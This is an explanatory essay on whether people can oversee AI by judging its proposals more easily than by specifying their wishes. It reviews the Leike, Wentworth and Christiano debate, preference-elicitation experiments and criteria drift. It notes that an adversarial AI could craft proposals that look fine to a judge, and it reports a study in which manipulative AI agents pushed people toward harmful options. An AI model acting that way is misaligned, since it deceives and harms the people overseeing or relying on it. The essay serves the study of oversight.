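# When judging AI-proposed options is easier for people than specifying what they want

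## What the claim says, and what “easier” can mean

People can steer an AI system through specification or evaluation. In specification, they say in advance what they want, as an instruction, a rule, a list of criteria or a reward function (a formula that scores outcomes). In evaluation, they wait for the system to propose something and then judge how good it is. Many plans for overseeing AI rely on evaluation and assume that a person can judge what an AI offers more easily than the same person could produce it or describe it beforehand.

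The best-known version of this premise is that evaluation is easier than generation, which is one of five reasons for optimism in Jan Leike's *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). Generation here means producing a candidate answer, plan or design. When he wrote the essay, Leike led OpenAI's research on alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. If the premise is true, people can supervise work they could not have done themselves by judging the results and training the system on those judgements, as developers do when they train chatbots on people's comparisons of answers. Otherwise, supervisors have to be about as capable as the system, and supervision fails once the system surpasses them.

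Leike argues mostly from familiar cases. Spectators can see who is winning a football match they could not play in, and shoppers can compare phones they could not build. The only case with numbers is NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, where a paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours to produce and about 12 hours in total to review, yet separate committees agree on acceptance or rejection 77 per cent of the time. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers by lottery would agree on 62.5 per cent of them, and committees can agree and both be wrong. Leike also lists exceptions. Writing one's own signature is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine, and buyers of nutritional supplements cannot tell what is in the bottle. There is a separate dispute over whether the premise covers alignment research that AI systems produce,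 and Leike's *Alignment is not solved* (2026) reports little progress on “hard fuzzy tasks”.

### Four tasks under one slogan

Suppose a family is planning a week in Lisbon, and the grandmother cannot manage stairs. They could write the itinerary themselves (generation). They could ask an AI for one itinerary and decide whether it meets a requirement, such as avoiding stairs (verification). They could ask for three itineraries and pick one (selection). Or they could write down what makes a week good for them before they see any itinerary (specification).

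Leike's slogan compares evaluation with generation. But when an AI writes a family's itinerary, the family's alternative to judging it is to give the AI a better description of what they want. Evidence that people check a plan faster than they write one doesn't show whether judging is easier than writing that description.

The tasks also differ in difficulty. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) defines them using the set of correct answers to a question. Generating means producing any answer in the set, verifying means deciding whether a given answer belongs to it, and discriminating means picking the one correct answer from a list in which all the others are wrong. Anyone who can verify can also discriminate, by verifying each answer in turn. But someone who can discriminate may not be able to verify, because discriminating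 relies on the guarantee that a correct answer is present. Telling a correct answer from wrong ones is therefore easier than verifying an answer on its own.

Judging options can be much easier than specifying what one wants. Chandak and colleagues trained a small language model to pick the right option in multiple-choice tests without seeing the questions. On MMLU-Pro, where each question has ten options and guessing yields 10 per cent, the model reached 41 per cent. Something in the wording of the wrong options helped the model rule them out. The family can benefit from the same effect if two of the three itineraries are plainly bad. If all three are bad, though, the family can use the same skill to pick the least bad one and get no sign that it is bad.

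Specification differs from both judging and listing, and it sometimes gives better results than either. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, gave language models short word lists and mechanical rules such as “contains a double letter”. The study measured accuracy by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when an answer omits words that belong or includes words that do not. The models scored between 0.60 and 0.77 when they judged the words one at a time, with larger models scoring higher. They scored between 0.26 and 0.48 when they listed all the qualifying words at once, and about 0.99 when they wrote the rule as a small program. This last task was close to copying because the prompt had already stated the rule, but people who know exactly what they want and can say it briefly are in the same position.

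Chen and colleagues also planted mistakes in finished lists and asked models to review them. The models caught wrong inclusions six to seven times as often as omissions. The ratio may not hold for people, but the reason for it probably does, since reviewers can see a wrong entry on the page but have to think of a missing one themselves. A family rereading its brief for Lisbon will strike out "surfing lessons" if nobody surfs, but nothing in the brief will remind them that they forgot to mention the stairs.

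### Sudoku, halting programs and piles of sand

The formal argument for the premise comes from computer science. Suppose the family wants a walking route past twelve sights that is shorter than ten kilometres. They can check a given route by adding up eleven distances, but to find one they may have to search among 479,001,600 possible orders. Problems of this kind belong to a class called NP, in which every yes answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. “Quickly” means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The class P holds the problems that a computer can also solve quickly. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, which would mean that some problems are quick to check but slow to solve. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) notes that anyone with a verifier also has a generator, since they can propose candidates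 and test each one, and that the gap between the two is the work of searching. P versus NP is the open question of whether one can always avoid that search.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth objects, in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, that NP by definition contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. So the argument is only that verification is easier than generation where verification is easy, which Wentworth calls “rather a less impressive claim”. The post gives the counterexample of programs that halt. It is trivial to write one, such as a program that prints a word and stops, but no general procedure can check whether an arbitrary program halts.

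Paul Christiano, whose own proposals for AI oversight rely heavily on delegation, answered with an example. Suppose you ask someone for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. If they bring one of 6.0000001 inches, checking it takes precise instruments and an exact definition of "tall", but you can ask for a taller pile instead. In the same way, someone who wants a program that halts can reject any program that does not obviously halt. The judge never has to settle the borderline cases, as long as some good answers are easy to check and the other party can supply one of them. The family can do this too, by refusing any hotel whose listing does not mention a lift, though they will miss a few good hotels.

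Wentworth replied that this breaks down against an adversary, who will search for cases that look obviously fine and are not. In Wentworth's view, reviewing papers seems easier than writing them only because nobody requires reviewers to catch every error. Christiano answered that delegation needs only a meaningful chance of catching faults, and that a fault is usually easy to confirm once pointed out. Christiano had looked at results from the Underhanded C contest, whose entrants hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and thought laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly after an explanation. Wentworth was not persuaded, because nobody would report flaws that nobody can recognise. The halting problem refutes the slogan as a universal law, but Christiano's reply preserves it for judges who may reject freely and who face no adversary searching for flaws they would miss.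 Leike had already granted part of this, warning that adversarial proposals may be much harder to evaluate than ordinary ones.

The halting example also works because so many programs halt. Chandak and colleagues show that generation gets easier as the number of correct answers grows. If someone draws answers at random and tests each one, the average number of draws needed is the number of possible answers divided by the number of correct ones. If one Lisbon week in twenty would suit the family, they would need twenty draws on average. Chandak and colleagues compare the set of correct answers to a dartboard, which is easier to hit when it is bigger, though its exact edge may be hard to trace. But verification does not always get harder as the number of correct answers grows. For example, half of all whole numbers are odd, and anyone can tell whether a number is odd from its last digit.

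### Time, errors and knowledge

“Easier” might mean taking less time and effort. Whether checking is easier than producing in this sense depends on the task, as the AI researcher Jason Wei shows in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*. A sudoku takes much longer to solve than to check, but checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and proposing a diet of bison and broccoli takes seconds, while testing it takes years. Wei adds that preparing an answer key or a good set of software tests can make every later check quick.

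"Easier" might instead mean fewer errors. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three AI models checked their own solutions to difficult mathematics problems step by step, with human annotators as the standard. The share of steps they judged accurately was consistently higher than the share they had solved correctly. But a checker who approved every step would match the second share exactly, so exceeding it is a weak test. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) corrects for this by subtracting the score of someone who always gives the more common verdict. A useful checker has to beat that score. If an AI gets 95 per cent of hotels right, a family that judges them with 90 per cent accuracy would make fewer mistakes by accepting them all.

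"Easier" might also mean that the task takes less knowledge. Readers can see that Shakespeare's prose is brilliant, as Davidson and colleagues note, without being able to explain why or write anything like it. The case for judging over specifying is also strongest here, since a person who cannot explain what makes something good cannot write it into a brief. But judging can take less knowledge and still take more time. Checking that every restaurant in the itinerary opens on Mondays takes an hour and no knowledge of Lisbon, whereas someone who knows the city might write a sound plan in half that time.

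This last sense of “easier” is closely related to the difference in memory research between recall (producing an item from memory) and recognition (identifying it when it appears). Recognition is usually easier. Davidson and colleagues found the same order in language models trained on invented facts, which could confirm a fact before they could produce it. The known exception comes from Tulving's *When is recall higher than recognition?* (1968). Sixteen students learned 48 word pairs, such as “tooth” and “ache”, until they could supply the second word of every pair on two successive rounds. Tulving then gave them a sheet with those second words mixed among 48 new ones, and unlimited time. On average they recognised only 43.4 of the 48 words, though they had just recalled all of them. The sheet left out the first word of each pair, which had served as a cue. Muter's *Recognition failure of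 recallable words in semantic memory* (1978) reports a much larger effect for names, with people failing to recognise 53.4 per cent of the names that they later recalled. The Psychonomic Society's *Fickle memory! Why can I recall a thing but not recognize it?* describes experiments from 2021 in which such failures were more common when people had recalled the word from a cue than when they had recalled it freely. So a person looking at an option may not think of everything they know that is relevant to it. A photograph of a hotel front may not remind them of the grandmother's knees, though the question “who is travelling?” would.

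Counting errors also requires a standard, which can be either the person's own preferences (whether the family liked the week) or an outcome in the world (whether the train they had to catch was running). A timetable can settle the train question in advance. The family has more authority than anyone else on its own preferences, but it can still be wrong about them. Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) illustrates this with a fridge. A shopper cannot specify a formula that picks out the best fridge by their own long-term values, and could not verify someone else's proof that a given fridge is the best, because those values match neither what they say they want (stated preference) nor what their choices imply (revealed preference). Wentworth thinks most household goods have flaws of this sort. For example, a chair and desk can leave a person with a sore neck hours later.

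Critics in the post's comments replied that this attacks a different claim, since judging a chair can be hard and still be far easier than building one. That is a fair defence of Leike's comparison, but it is less help to someone choosing between judging an AI's proposals and writing it a brief, because that choice depends on how often each goes wrong and how serious the mistakes are.

### An accounting rule

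That choice comes down to a sum. Judging is the better route when

*n* × *t* + *p* × *L* < *s* + *q* × *M*

On the left, *n* is the number of options, *t* is the effort of inspecting one, *p* is the chance of a wrong pick and *L* is the resulting loss. On the right, *s* is the effort of writing the specification, *q* is the chance that it is wrong and *M* is the resulting loss. The resources the AI uses to produce options are small enough to ignore.

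These numbers are illustrative. The family values its time at €30 an hour and a spoiled week at €400, whether the cause is a bad pick or an incomplete brief. Inspecting four itineraries at 15 minutes each costs €30, and a 10 per cent chance of picking a bad one adds €40, for a total of €70. Writing a careful brief takes half an hour, or €15, and a 20 per cent chance of leaving out something important adds €80, for a total of €95. Judging is therefore €25 cheaper. Each further itinerary costs €7.50 to inspect, so if the chance of a wrong pick stays the same, judging is cheaper with up to seven options but more expensive with eight. With four options, judging becomes more expensive once the chance of a wrong pick passes about 16 per cent.

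The chance of a wrong pick may change as the number of options grows. A longer list may include a better week, or a bad one that looks wonderful, or both. The family can also combine the two approaches by typing "no stairs" before asking for the four itineraries. This takes at most a minute, or 50 cents of their time, and is worth it if it lowers the chance of a wrong pick by more than an eighth of a percentage point.

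## Lottery choices: describing a preference to an AI or showing it

The family going to Lisbon could choose between a few pairs of hotels and let an AI infer their tastes, instead of describing the week they want. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compares these two methods using lotteries. Lotteries suit this comparison because people differ in how much risk they like and anyone can read a whole lottery in a few seconds.

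The 267 US adults in the analysis first chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. In one pair, lottery A paid $3 for certain, while lottery B had an 80 per cent chance of paying $4 and otherwise paid nothing. The screen also showed summary figures for each lottery, such as its average and lowest payment. Next, people wrote a prompt telling an AI how to choose between lotteries for them. They could look back at their 13 choices while writing, had to spend at least a minute on the page and saw no examples. They then decided whether an agent acting for them should receive their choices or their prompt. Finally, they chose one lottery from each of 13 new pairs that resembled the first ones.

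Two copies of Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.5 predicted the 13 new choices. One copy, the choice agent, saw only the person's earlier choices, and the other, the prompt agent, saw only the prompt. People had a reason to take both tasks seriously because their bonus could come from a lottery that either agent had picked for them. They did not know that their new choices would be used to test the agents, so they had no reason to make those choices match what they had written.

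The choice agent predicted 74 per cent of the new choices (9.6 of 13 lotteries) and the prompt agent 71 per cent (9.2 of 13). Predictions that used no information about the person scored 65 per cent, which is a fairer baseline than the 50 per cent expected from random guessing. The prompts therefore added six points to that baseline and the choices added nine. A standard economic model of risk-taking, fitted to each person's first 13 choices, scored 75 per cent. Much of the remaining 25 per cent is probably due to people choosing inconsistently, which no description could capture.

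An agent that saw only two of a person's choices did as well as one that had the prompt. Showing a preference therefore takes very little time when each option is one line long. The Lisbon itineraries take 15 minutes each, so two choices between pairs would take the family an hour, while a careful brief would take only half an hour.

### Why the prompts fell short

To find out whether people wrote poor prompts or the AI misread good ones, Ellis and Huang had Claude write a prompt from each person's 13 choices, under the same instructions the person had received. An agent given these AI-written prompts predicted 73 per cent of the new choices, nearly as many as the choice agent. A short prompt can therefore convey most of what 13 choices reveal, and an AI can act on it, but the prompts people wrote themselves did not convey as much. In the paper's April version, which had 147 participants,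 Ellis and Huang also applied each person's own prompt to the first 13 choices. It matched only 69 per cent of them, although the person could see all 13 while writing.

Some of the errors may come from rules that sound right but are too broad. Someone who enjoys a gamble might write "go for the biggest prize". One of the new pairs offered a lottery that paid $15 or $11.50 with equal chances, and another that paid $15.50 a quarter of the time and $2.50 otherwise. An agent that followed the instruction literally would pick the second lottery, giving up $7.50 on average for a chance at an extra 50 cents. In the April version, the choice agent had a statistically significant lead on easy pairs like this one but not on the hard pairs, where the averages were close.

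A preference may also be hard to describe because it doesn't follow a single rule. Besides the pair above ($3 for certain or an 80 per cent chance of $4), people had to choose between a 25 per cent chance of $3 and a 20 per cent chance of $4. This is the first pair with both chances divided by four. According to expected utility theory, the standard economic account of choice under risk, a person multiplies the value they place on each prize by the chance of winning it, and takes the lottery with the higher total. If *u* stands for that value, and winning nothing counts as zero, preferring the certain $3 means that

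*u*($3) > 0.8 × *u*($4)

Dividing both sides by four gives

0.25 × *u*($3) > 0.2 × *u*($4)

so the same person should also prefer the 25 per cent chance of $3. Many people switch to the $4 lottery instead. This is an Allais-type pattern, named after the economist Maurice Allais, who drew attention to such reversals in 1953.

If a person switches, an AI told to "play it safe" will get the second choice wrong, and one told to "take the higher average" will get the first wrong. An accurate prompt would say that the person accepts a lower average payout for certainty, but not for slightly better odds between two long shots. That prompt is short, but the person can write it only after noticing the pattern in their choices.

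Each person had four opportunities in the first 13 questions to show a pattern of this kind, including reversals in the opposite direction. In the April version, 76 per cent of people showed at least one. The two agents were about equally accurate for people who showed none. With each additional pattern, accuracy fell by 4.4 points for the prompt agent but only 2.2 for the choice agent. Carelessness explains some of the fall, since a person choosing at random would show two of the four patterns on average. But it doesn't explain why the gap between the agents widened, because random choices are equally hard for both to predict and would narrow the gap.

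### Which to send, or both

The choice agent did better for 46 per cent of people and the prompt agent for 28 per cent, while the two tied for 27 per cent. Few people seem to have known which agent would do better for them. Where one agent did better than the other, 56 per cent of people had picked the better one, which is not reliably different from chance (p = 0.133). This was hard to judge, because with only 13 questions one odd choice can change which agent does better. The group averages are clearer evidence of a mistake. In the April version, people who sent their prompt expected it to beat their choices by 7.3 points, but it did 4.1 points worse. When participants explained their decision, 77 per cent mentioned the AI's abilities and only 50 per cent mentioned their own ability to communicate.

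In the April version, an agent given both the prompt and the choices correctly predicted 72 per cent of the new choices, compared with 75 per cent for the choice agent. The prompt and the choices pointed to different lotteries in a quarter of cases. In those cases Claude followed the prompt about two times out of three, although the choices were right more often.

This is not clearly a fault, since people sometimes write an instruction because they want to depart from their habits. If the family has always rented top-floor flats without a lift, it wants "no stairs" to override that history. But this also means that adding examples may not fix a flawed brief.

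Ellis and Huang repeated the analysis with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Choices again beat prompts, but by a smaller margin. When the two conflicted, GPT-5.4 followed the choices about half the time, and giving it both worked about as well as giving it the choices alone. The prompts GPT-5.4 wrote were no better than people's, but Claude's prompts were better, even when GPT-5.4 used them. The main result therefore holds for both models, but the quality of an AI-written prompt depends on which AI writes it.

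### How much the three points mean

The experiment is good evidence that people have preferences they can act on but cannot put into words well. The disadvantage of describing them was small here, at less than half a lottery in 13. It could be larger where preferences have more parts, or smaller where people have practice describing them. The prompt writers had only one attempt, without feedback, whereas in other experiments an AI asks people questions before it acts.

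An agent succeeded in this experiment if it matched what a person chose later, whether or not the choice was wise. One of the new pairs consisted of a lottery that paid at most $2, and sometimes nothing, and one that paid at least $1, and $3 half the time. If someone chose the first by mistake, an agent that copied the mistake scored a point, and an agent that followed the instruction "get me the most money" lost one. A model of a person's judgements can outperform the person when there is an outside result to check against, but here the person's own choices were the only standard.

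Ellis and Huang add that lotteries leave out present bias, the tendency to favour whatever comes soonest, and the wish to look good to others. Both are known to make what people choose differ from what they say. When present bias is strong, people's choices may be less trustworthy than their prompts. For example, if someone orders takeaways every night but asks an AI to plan healthy meals, an agent that relied on their past orders would serve them badly.

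### Urgent emails and difficult ones

People may also be wrong about which considerations matter to them. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (Lai, Buçinca and colleagues, 2026) studied when people want an AI to draft an email for them. GPT-5 wrote 16 scenarios about the inbox of a project manager at a technology company, one for each combination of four features: whether the email was urgent, the reply took much effort, the sender was important and the request was routine. Fifty people who handle email at work each saw 15 pairs of scenarios and chose the one in each pair where they would rather have help, which gave 750 comparisons. Afterwards they ranked the four features by importance.

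People ranked urgency as the most important factor, with an average rank of 2.06, but it had no correlation with their choices. The effort of writing the reply had a correlation of 0.60. The paper overstates this result by calling it a complete inversion, since people overrated urgency but still ranked effort a close second, at 2.18.

Lai and colleagues then tested how much this mistake would hurt a designer who believed the rankings. They compared simple rules that predict a person's choice by adding up the four features with different weights.

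| Basis for the prediction | Urgency | Effort | Sender | Type of request | Choices predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What people said | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 57.7% |
| Equal weights | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 58.9% |
| What people chose | 0% | 55% | 22.5% | 22.5% | 61.3% |

Always giving the more common answer would have scored 55.2 per cent, so what people said was of some use, but ignoring it and weighting everything equally worked slightly better. The first and last rules differed by 3.6 points, or 27 of the 750 comparisons. The last rule had an advantage because its weights came from the same comparisons it was tested on. But Lai and colleagues also tested a machine-learning model on comparisons held back from its training, and it scored 60.5 per cent, so the advantage of going by choices does not come only from that overlap.

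The sample is small, and the correlations are based on 16 scenarios. With so few, a correlation must reach about 0.5 to be statistically significant, so a result near zero does not rule out a modest effect of urgency. The deadlines were also imaginary. Reading that a reply is due by the end of the day is different from having an hour left to write it, and people may have been describing what they do under real pressure.

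The reasons people gave changed over time, however. They mentioned urgency in 20 per cent of the explanations they gave right after a choice, but 66 per cent of them mentioned it in the final survey. Lai and colleagues suggest that urgent emails come to mind easily because they are stressful, and that a deadline is a more respectable reason for wanting help than a dislike of effort.

### Stockings and strawberry jam

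Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people explain a choice by looking for a plausible cause, not by remembering how they made it. Their explanations are right when the real cause happens to be plausible and easy to notice. This would account for the emails, since urgency is a plausible reason to want help.

In Nisbett and Wilson's best-known study, 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered. In another study, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean" and "moon". Memorising them raised the share who later gave target words, such as "Tide" when asked to name a detergent, from 10 to 20 per cent. The students explained their answers by saying,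 for instance, that their mothers used Tide. Nisbett and Wilson had looked for situations in which people would be wrong about their reasons, so the studies do not show how often people are wrong in general.

Stating reasons for a preference may even change it. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had 49 students rate five strawberry jams and compared their ratings with those of experts. According to The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, the correlation was 0.55 for students who only rated the jams and 0.11 for students who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each one. If writing reasons has this effect, a brief can state its author's reasons accurately and still not describe what the author enjoys.

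The jam study is weaker evidence than its reputation suggests. Experts' ratings are an odd standard for what students like, and the students' ratings did agree with the reasons they wrote. Most of the students also tasted all five jams before explaining any, so they may have forgotten some of what they tasted. The MIT Press Reader mentions five students who gave their reasons after each jam and agreed with the experts more closely, but five people are too few to be conclusive.

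The main criticism of Nisbett and Wilson concerns the stockings. In their 2014 review, *Unconscious influences on decision making*, Newell and Shanks argue that position did not directly cause the choice. Shoppers usually look from left to right, and if they compare each pair with the one before and prefer the newer pair whenever it seems no worse, they end up with the last one. On this account, the shoppers chose by quality, as they said, and position mattered only because it set the order in which they looked. Newell and Shanks compare this to someone who views flats from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one. Nobody would say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced that person. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes the related point that researchers have confused the causes of a decision with the process of deciding.

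This is a good defence of the shoppers' self-knowledge, but it does not help them instruct an assistant. An assistant told to "buy the pair of the best quality" could not have predicted which of four identical pairs they would take.

Newell and Shanks also point to later research in which people predicted their own responses better than observers did. The strongest recent evidence for such self-knowledge is *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), which reports five studies with 1,144 people. Participants made 100 choices between homes to rent or between films, each described by nine attributes, and then rated how much each attribute had mattered to them. Morris and colleagues also estimated these weights from the choices. The average correlation between the ratings and the estimates was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of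 homes and 0.57 for films. About half of the people in the studies of homes had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but without them the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82. Observers who saw all of a person's choices described that person's weights less accurately than the person did.

These people could see the nine attributes both when choosing and when explaining. Participants in the email study had to pick the features out of a story, and the lottery players had to write their instructions from scratch. So the family might write a better brief from a list that included price, noise and stairs than from a blank page.

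A list of weights leaves out how a person combines the attributes, though. Morris and colleagues also asked people about this, for example whether they had ignored all but the most important attribute. These reports were much more weakly related to the choices than the reported weights were. An Allais-type pattern also depends on how people combine attributes. A lottery player can know that they care about both safety and prize money without noticing that they give up $4 for safety only when the $3 is certain.

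## Prompts, email rules and graded answers: learning one's criteria from examples

People who struggle to describe their preferences from scratch may still be able to answer questions about them. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, tested whether an AI could ask those questions. This approach falls between specifying and judging, because people still say in advance what they want, but the AI suggests things to consider and can ask them to judge a concrete case.

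Each of the 388 participants had five minutes to convey their views on one of three topics: which online articles they would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which strings of characters look like a proper email address. Some wrote a prompt. Others talked to OpenAI's GPT-4, which either asked yes-or-no questions, asked open questions or invented cases for them to judge. For the article topic, two more groups labelled real news items as interesting or not. Each combination of topic and method had between 19 and 31 people.

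GPT-4 asked about cases that few people would think to put in a prompt. For example, it asked one participant about stealing bread when they could afford to buy it but the shop was closed. The participant said this would be wrong because breaking in would damage the shop.

Each participant then answered yes or no to a set of new cases, and GPT-4 used what that person had written or said earlier to estimate the probability of a yes. The score was the probability GPT-4 had given to the person's actual answer, so an estimate of 0.8 scored 0.8 if the person said yes and 0.2 if they said no. Li and colleagues subtracted the score GPT-4 got with no information about the person to measure the improvement due to the method.

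They also measured how quickly the improvement came by plotting it against time and taking the area under the curve. Suppose one method gains ten points during the first minute and nothing afterwards, while another climbs steadily to ten points over five minutes. The two methods tie on the final score, but the first has an area of 45 and the second has 25.

Yes-or-no questions beat written prompts on all three topics, though the groups were too small to establish this for the bread topic. The AI-led methods beat written prompts in six of ten comparisons on the final score and seven of ten on the area. The paper counts ten comparisons, although three methods on three topics make nine. People found the AI-led methods no more demanding than writing a prompt, and often less demanding.

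For articles, the AI-led methods, especially open questions, did significantly better than labelling. Examples beat descriptions in the lottery experiment, but lotteries differ only in their prizes and chances. Articles differ in many more ways, so knowing that someone likes one is little help in predicting whether they will like the next.

### The address that ended in .edu

GPT-4 did slightly worse with people's written prompts about email addresses than with no information. The difference could be chance, but Li and colleagues noticed that some people had written rules they did not hold. One wrote that "an email address should finish with .com or co.uk" and later accepted an address ending in .edu. An AI following this rule would have rejected addresses from almost every American university. The person could recognise a good address when they saw one, but their rule covered only the endings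 that had come to mind.

People noticed such gaps only when they saw the test cases. Before seeing them, those who had written prompts about articles gave themselves 5.3 out of 7 for how well they had covered their preferences. Afterwards they gave themselves 3.9. For the bread, the rating fell from 5.4 to 4.8.

An AI can fill these gaps cheaply by asking questions. If the Lisbon family spends five minutes answering, that time costs them €2.50 at their €30 an hour. With €400 at stake, the questions are worth asking if they lower the chance of a spoiled week by just over half a percentage point. Asking whether everyone can manage stairs would probably be enough to do that.

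Newer models can also learn to ask better questions. *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively* (2025) used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to train Qwen 2.5 to ask about incomplete writing assignments. The trained model scored 0.65 on the finished texts, compared with 0.57 for a version of GPT-4o that had learned from real brainstorming sessions and meetings.

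### Questions that people cannot answer yet

Asking people what they want helps only if they have an answer. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, asked 25 people to imagine shopping for a sweater with an AI's help. For each of ten features, such as price or neckline, they could state a preference, ask to see examples or ask for an explanation. Nobody stated a preference for all ten straight away, and 44 per cent asked for both examples and explanations at least once. Afterwards, they could state a preference in 85 per cent of cases where they had asked for examples and 75 per cent where they had asked for an explanation.

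Any written answer counted as a preference, so these figures do not show that people would have been happier with the sweater. But they do show a limit of clarifying questions, since someone who has never heard of the fabric lyocell cannot say whether they prefer it to viscose.

Saracay and colleagues then tested AI shopping assistants on simulated customers who knew only some of their preferences at first. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3 per cent of the time when it had the full list of preferences. When it had to talk to the customer for up to five turns and let them choose from its recommendations, the customer chose the right item only 27.6 per cent of the time. Much of this drop comes from the design of the simulated customers, who could not judge a feature until the assistant had helped them form a preference about it. Real shoppers may form some of these preferences without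 help.

The best time to show examples is less clear. In *When and How to Ask* (2026), people chose between possible replies from a system that recommends products. Early in the conversation they mostly preferred questions about attributes, and later they shifted towards reacting to specific items. This shows which questions people like, but they may learn more from others. The family might want to give its budget before seeing any hotels, but still need photographs to find out how much it cares about a balcony.

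### Prompts that beat labels

In *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024) found that written instructions did better. They asked 37 people who could not program to imagine running a YouTube channel whose videos on gun control had attracted many comments. Each person marked 100 comments as "keep" or "remove", then spent 15 minutes with each of three tools for building an automatic filter. One tool learned from further comments they labelled, another applied keyword rules they wrote, and the third gave their written prompt to a language model.

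Wang and colleagues compared each filter's decisions with the person's own 100 marks. Prompts had an F1 score 0.14 higher than labels and 0.11 higher than rules, mainly because they caught more of the unwanted comments. Overall accuracy was about the same for all three.

The tools used different software, which may account for part of the result. The people writing prompts also had two advantages over those in the lottery experiment. They could try a prompt on sample comments and revise it, and they had already judged 100 comments before specifying what they wanted in a prompt.

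On average, the prompts reached 95 per cent of their best F1 score within five minutes, and people then found it hard to improve them. Many found labelling comments easier when they had only a feeling about what they disliked. One participant trusted the algorithm to find the pattern in their labels more than they trusted themselves to describe it. However, filters built from labels generally missed more of the unwanted comments than those built from prompts.

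### Grading needs criteria, and grading produces criteria

Judging examples can also change what a person asks for. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) report seeing this when they tested EvalGen, a tool for developers who build products on language models. These products generate far more text than anyone can read, so developers need automatic checks that match their judgement.

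EvalGen starts by having GPT-4 suggest criteria, such as a word limit, which the user can edit, delete or add to. GPT-4 then writes several versions of a check for each criterion, as code or as instructions for another language model. Meanwhile, the user marks a sample of outputs as good or bad. For each criterion, EvalGen keeps the version whose passes and failures best match the user's marks.

Nine practitioners, including engineers, startup executives and consultants, tried the tool for up to 40 minutes while thinking aloud. The outputs came from GPT-3.5, which was instructed to pick up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets, describe them and leave out hashtags. Six participants started by asking for suggested criteria, one by writing a criterion, and two by grading.

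Five of the nine changed their criteria as they graded. They added criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and reinterpreted existing ones. One participant noticed that some outputs left out the hashtag "#Nike" but still listed Nike, and had to decide whether that was allowed. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," this person said. Two other participants disagreed on the same point, and one of them settled on a position only after grading several outputs. Shankar and colleagues call it criteria drift when grading outputs changes people's standards.

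Users need criteria to grade an output, but they discover their criteria by grading. Both participants who graded first found it useful, and one discovered rules that the original prompt had not included, but people who graded first still refined their criteria as they continued. Shankar and colleagues conclude that it is "impossible to completely determine evaluation criteria prior to human judging". They doubt that more time would lead to fixed criteria, because people adapted their criteria to the particular outputs they saw. A new model would make different mistakes and start the process again. They compare this to courts, which keep revising their standards as new cases arrive.

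The study shows that experienced people fail to anticipate some of their criteria, even when an AI suggests criteria. The evidence is too limited to call setting criteria in advance "impossible", since it comes from nine people doing one task, which most of them had not chosen. A developer who needs answers under 50 words can say so beforehand, and seeing outputs will not change that requirement.

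*Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) describes Attune, a later tool that takes this into account by helping users work out scoring rules from the outputs rather than from criteria written beforehand. Its designers argue that scoring outputs takes more than finding criteria. The user must also compare outputs to see what those with the same score share and what separates them from the rest, and the final rules must cover every case.

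### Learning what one wanted, or being moved

When people change their criteria, they may have learned what they wanted all along, or the outputs may have changed what they want. The Nike question looks like learning, since the original rule had not covered that case. Another change in the EvalGen study is harder to interpret. Two participants began by failing any output that listed something other than a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns. The strict rule may never have expressed what they wanted, or they may have lowered their standard to suit the model, in which case the first rule was the better guide.

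Li and colleagues checked whether talking to GPT-4 influenced people's answers. For each test case, they compared the share of people who said yes after GPT-4 questioned them with the share who said yes after only writing a prompt. The shares were similar, so they concluded there was no effect. This is evidence against large shifts in one direction. But a comparison between groups would miss individual changes that cancelled out, and with about 30 prompt writers per topic, chance alone can easily move a share by nine percentage points.

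GPT-4 also had no incentive to steer anyone. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), people rated their options before and after talking to an AI agent. Those who talked to agents designed to manipulate them later rated the best options lower and the harmful ones higher. An AI that asks questions or picks examples could have the same opportunity to steer people, so a change of mind is better evidence of learning when the AI has no incentive to cause it.

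People's standards can change without anyone persuading them. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzes 1.26 million votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed AI models. Voters can prefer one answer, call a tie or say that both are bad. The study covered only models that stayed the same between May 2023 and August 2024, so any change in the votes had to come from the voters, their questions or the website.

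For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average of 17.1 per cent. It rose by 1.30 points even for easy questions in English, which suggests that harder questions were not the main cause. Individual voters, identified imperfectly by their network addresses, became harsher over time. Later newcomers were also harsher on their first recorded vote, so they must have brought part of the higher standard with them.

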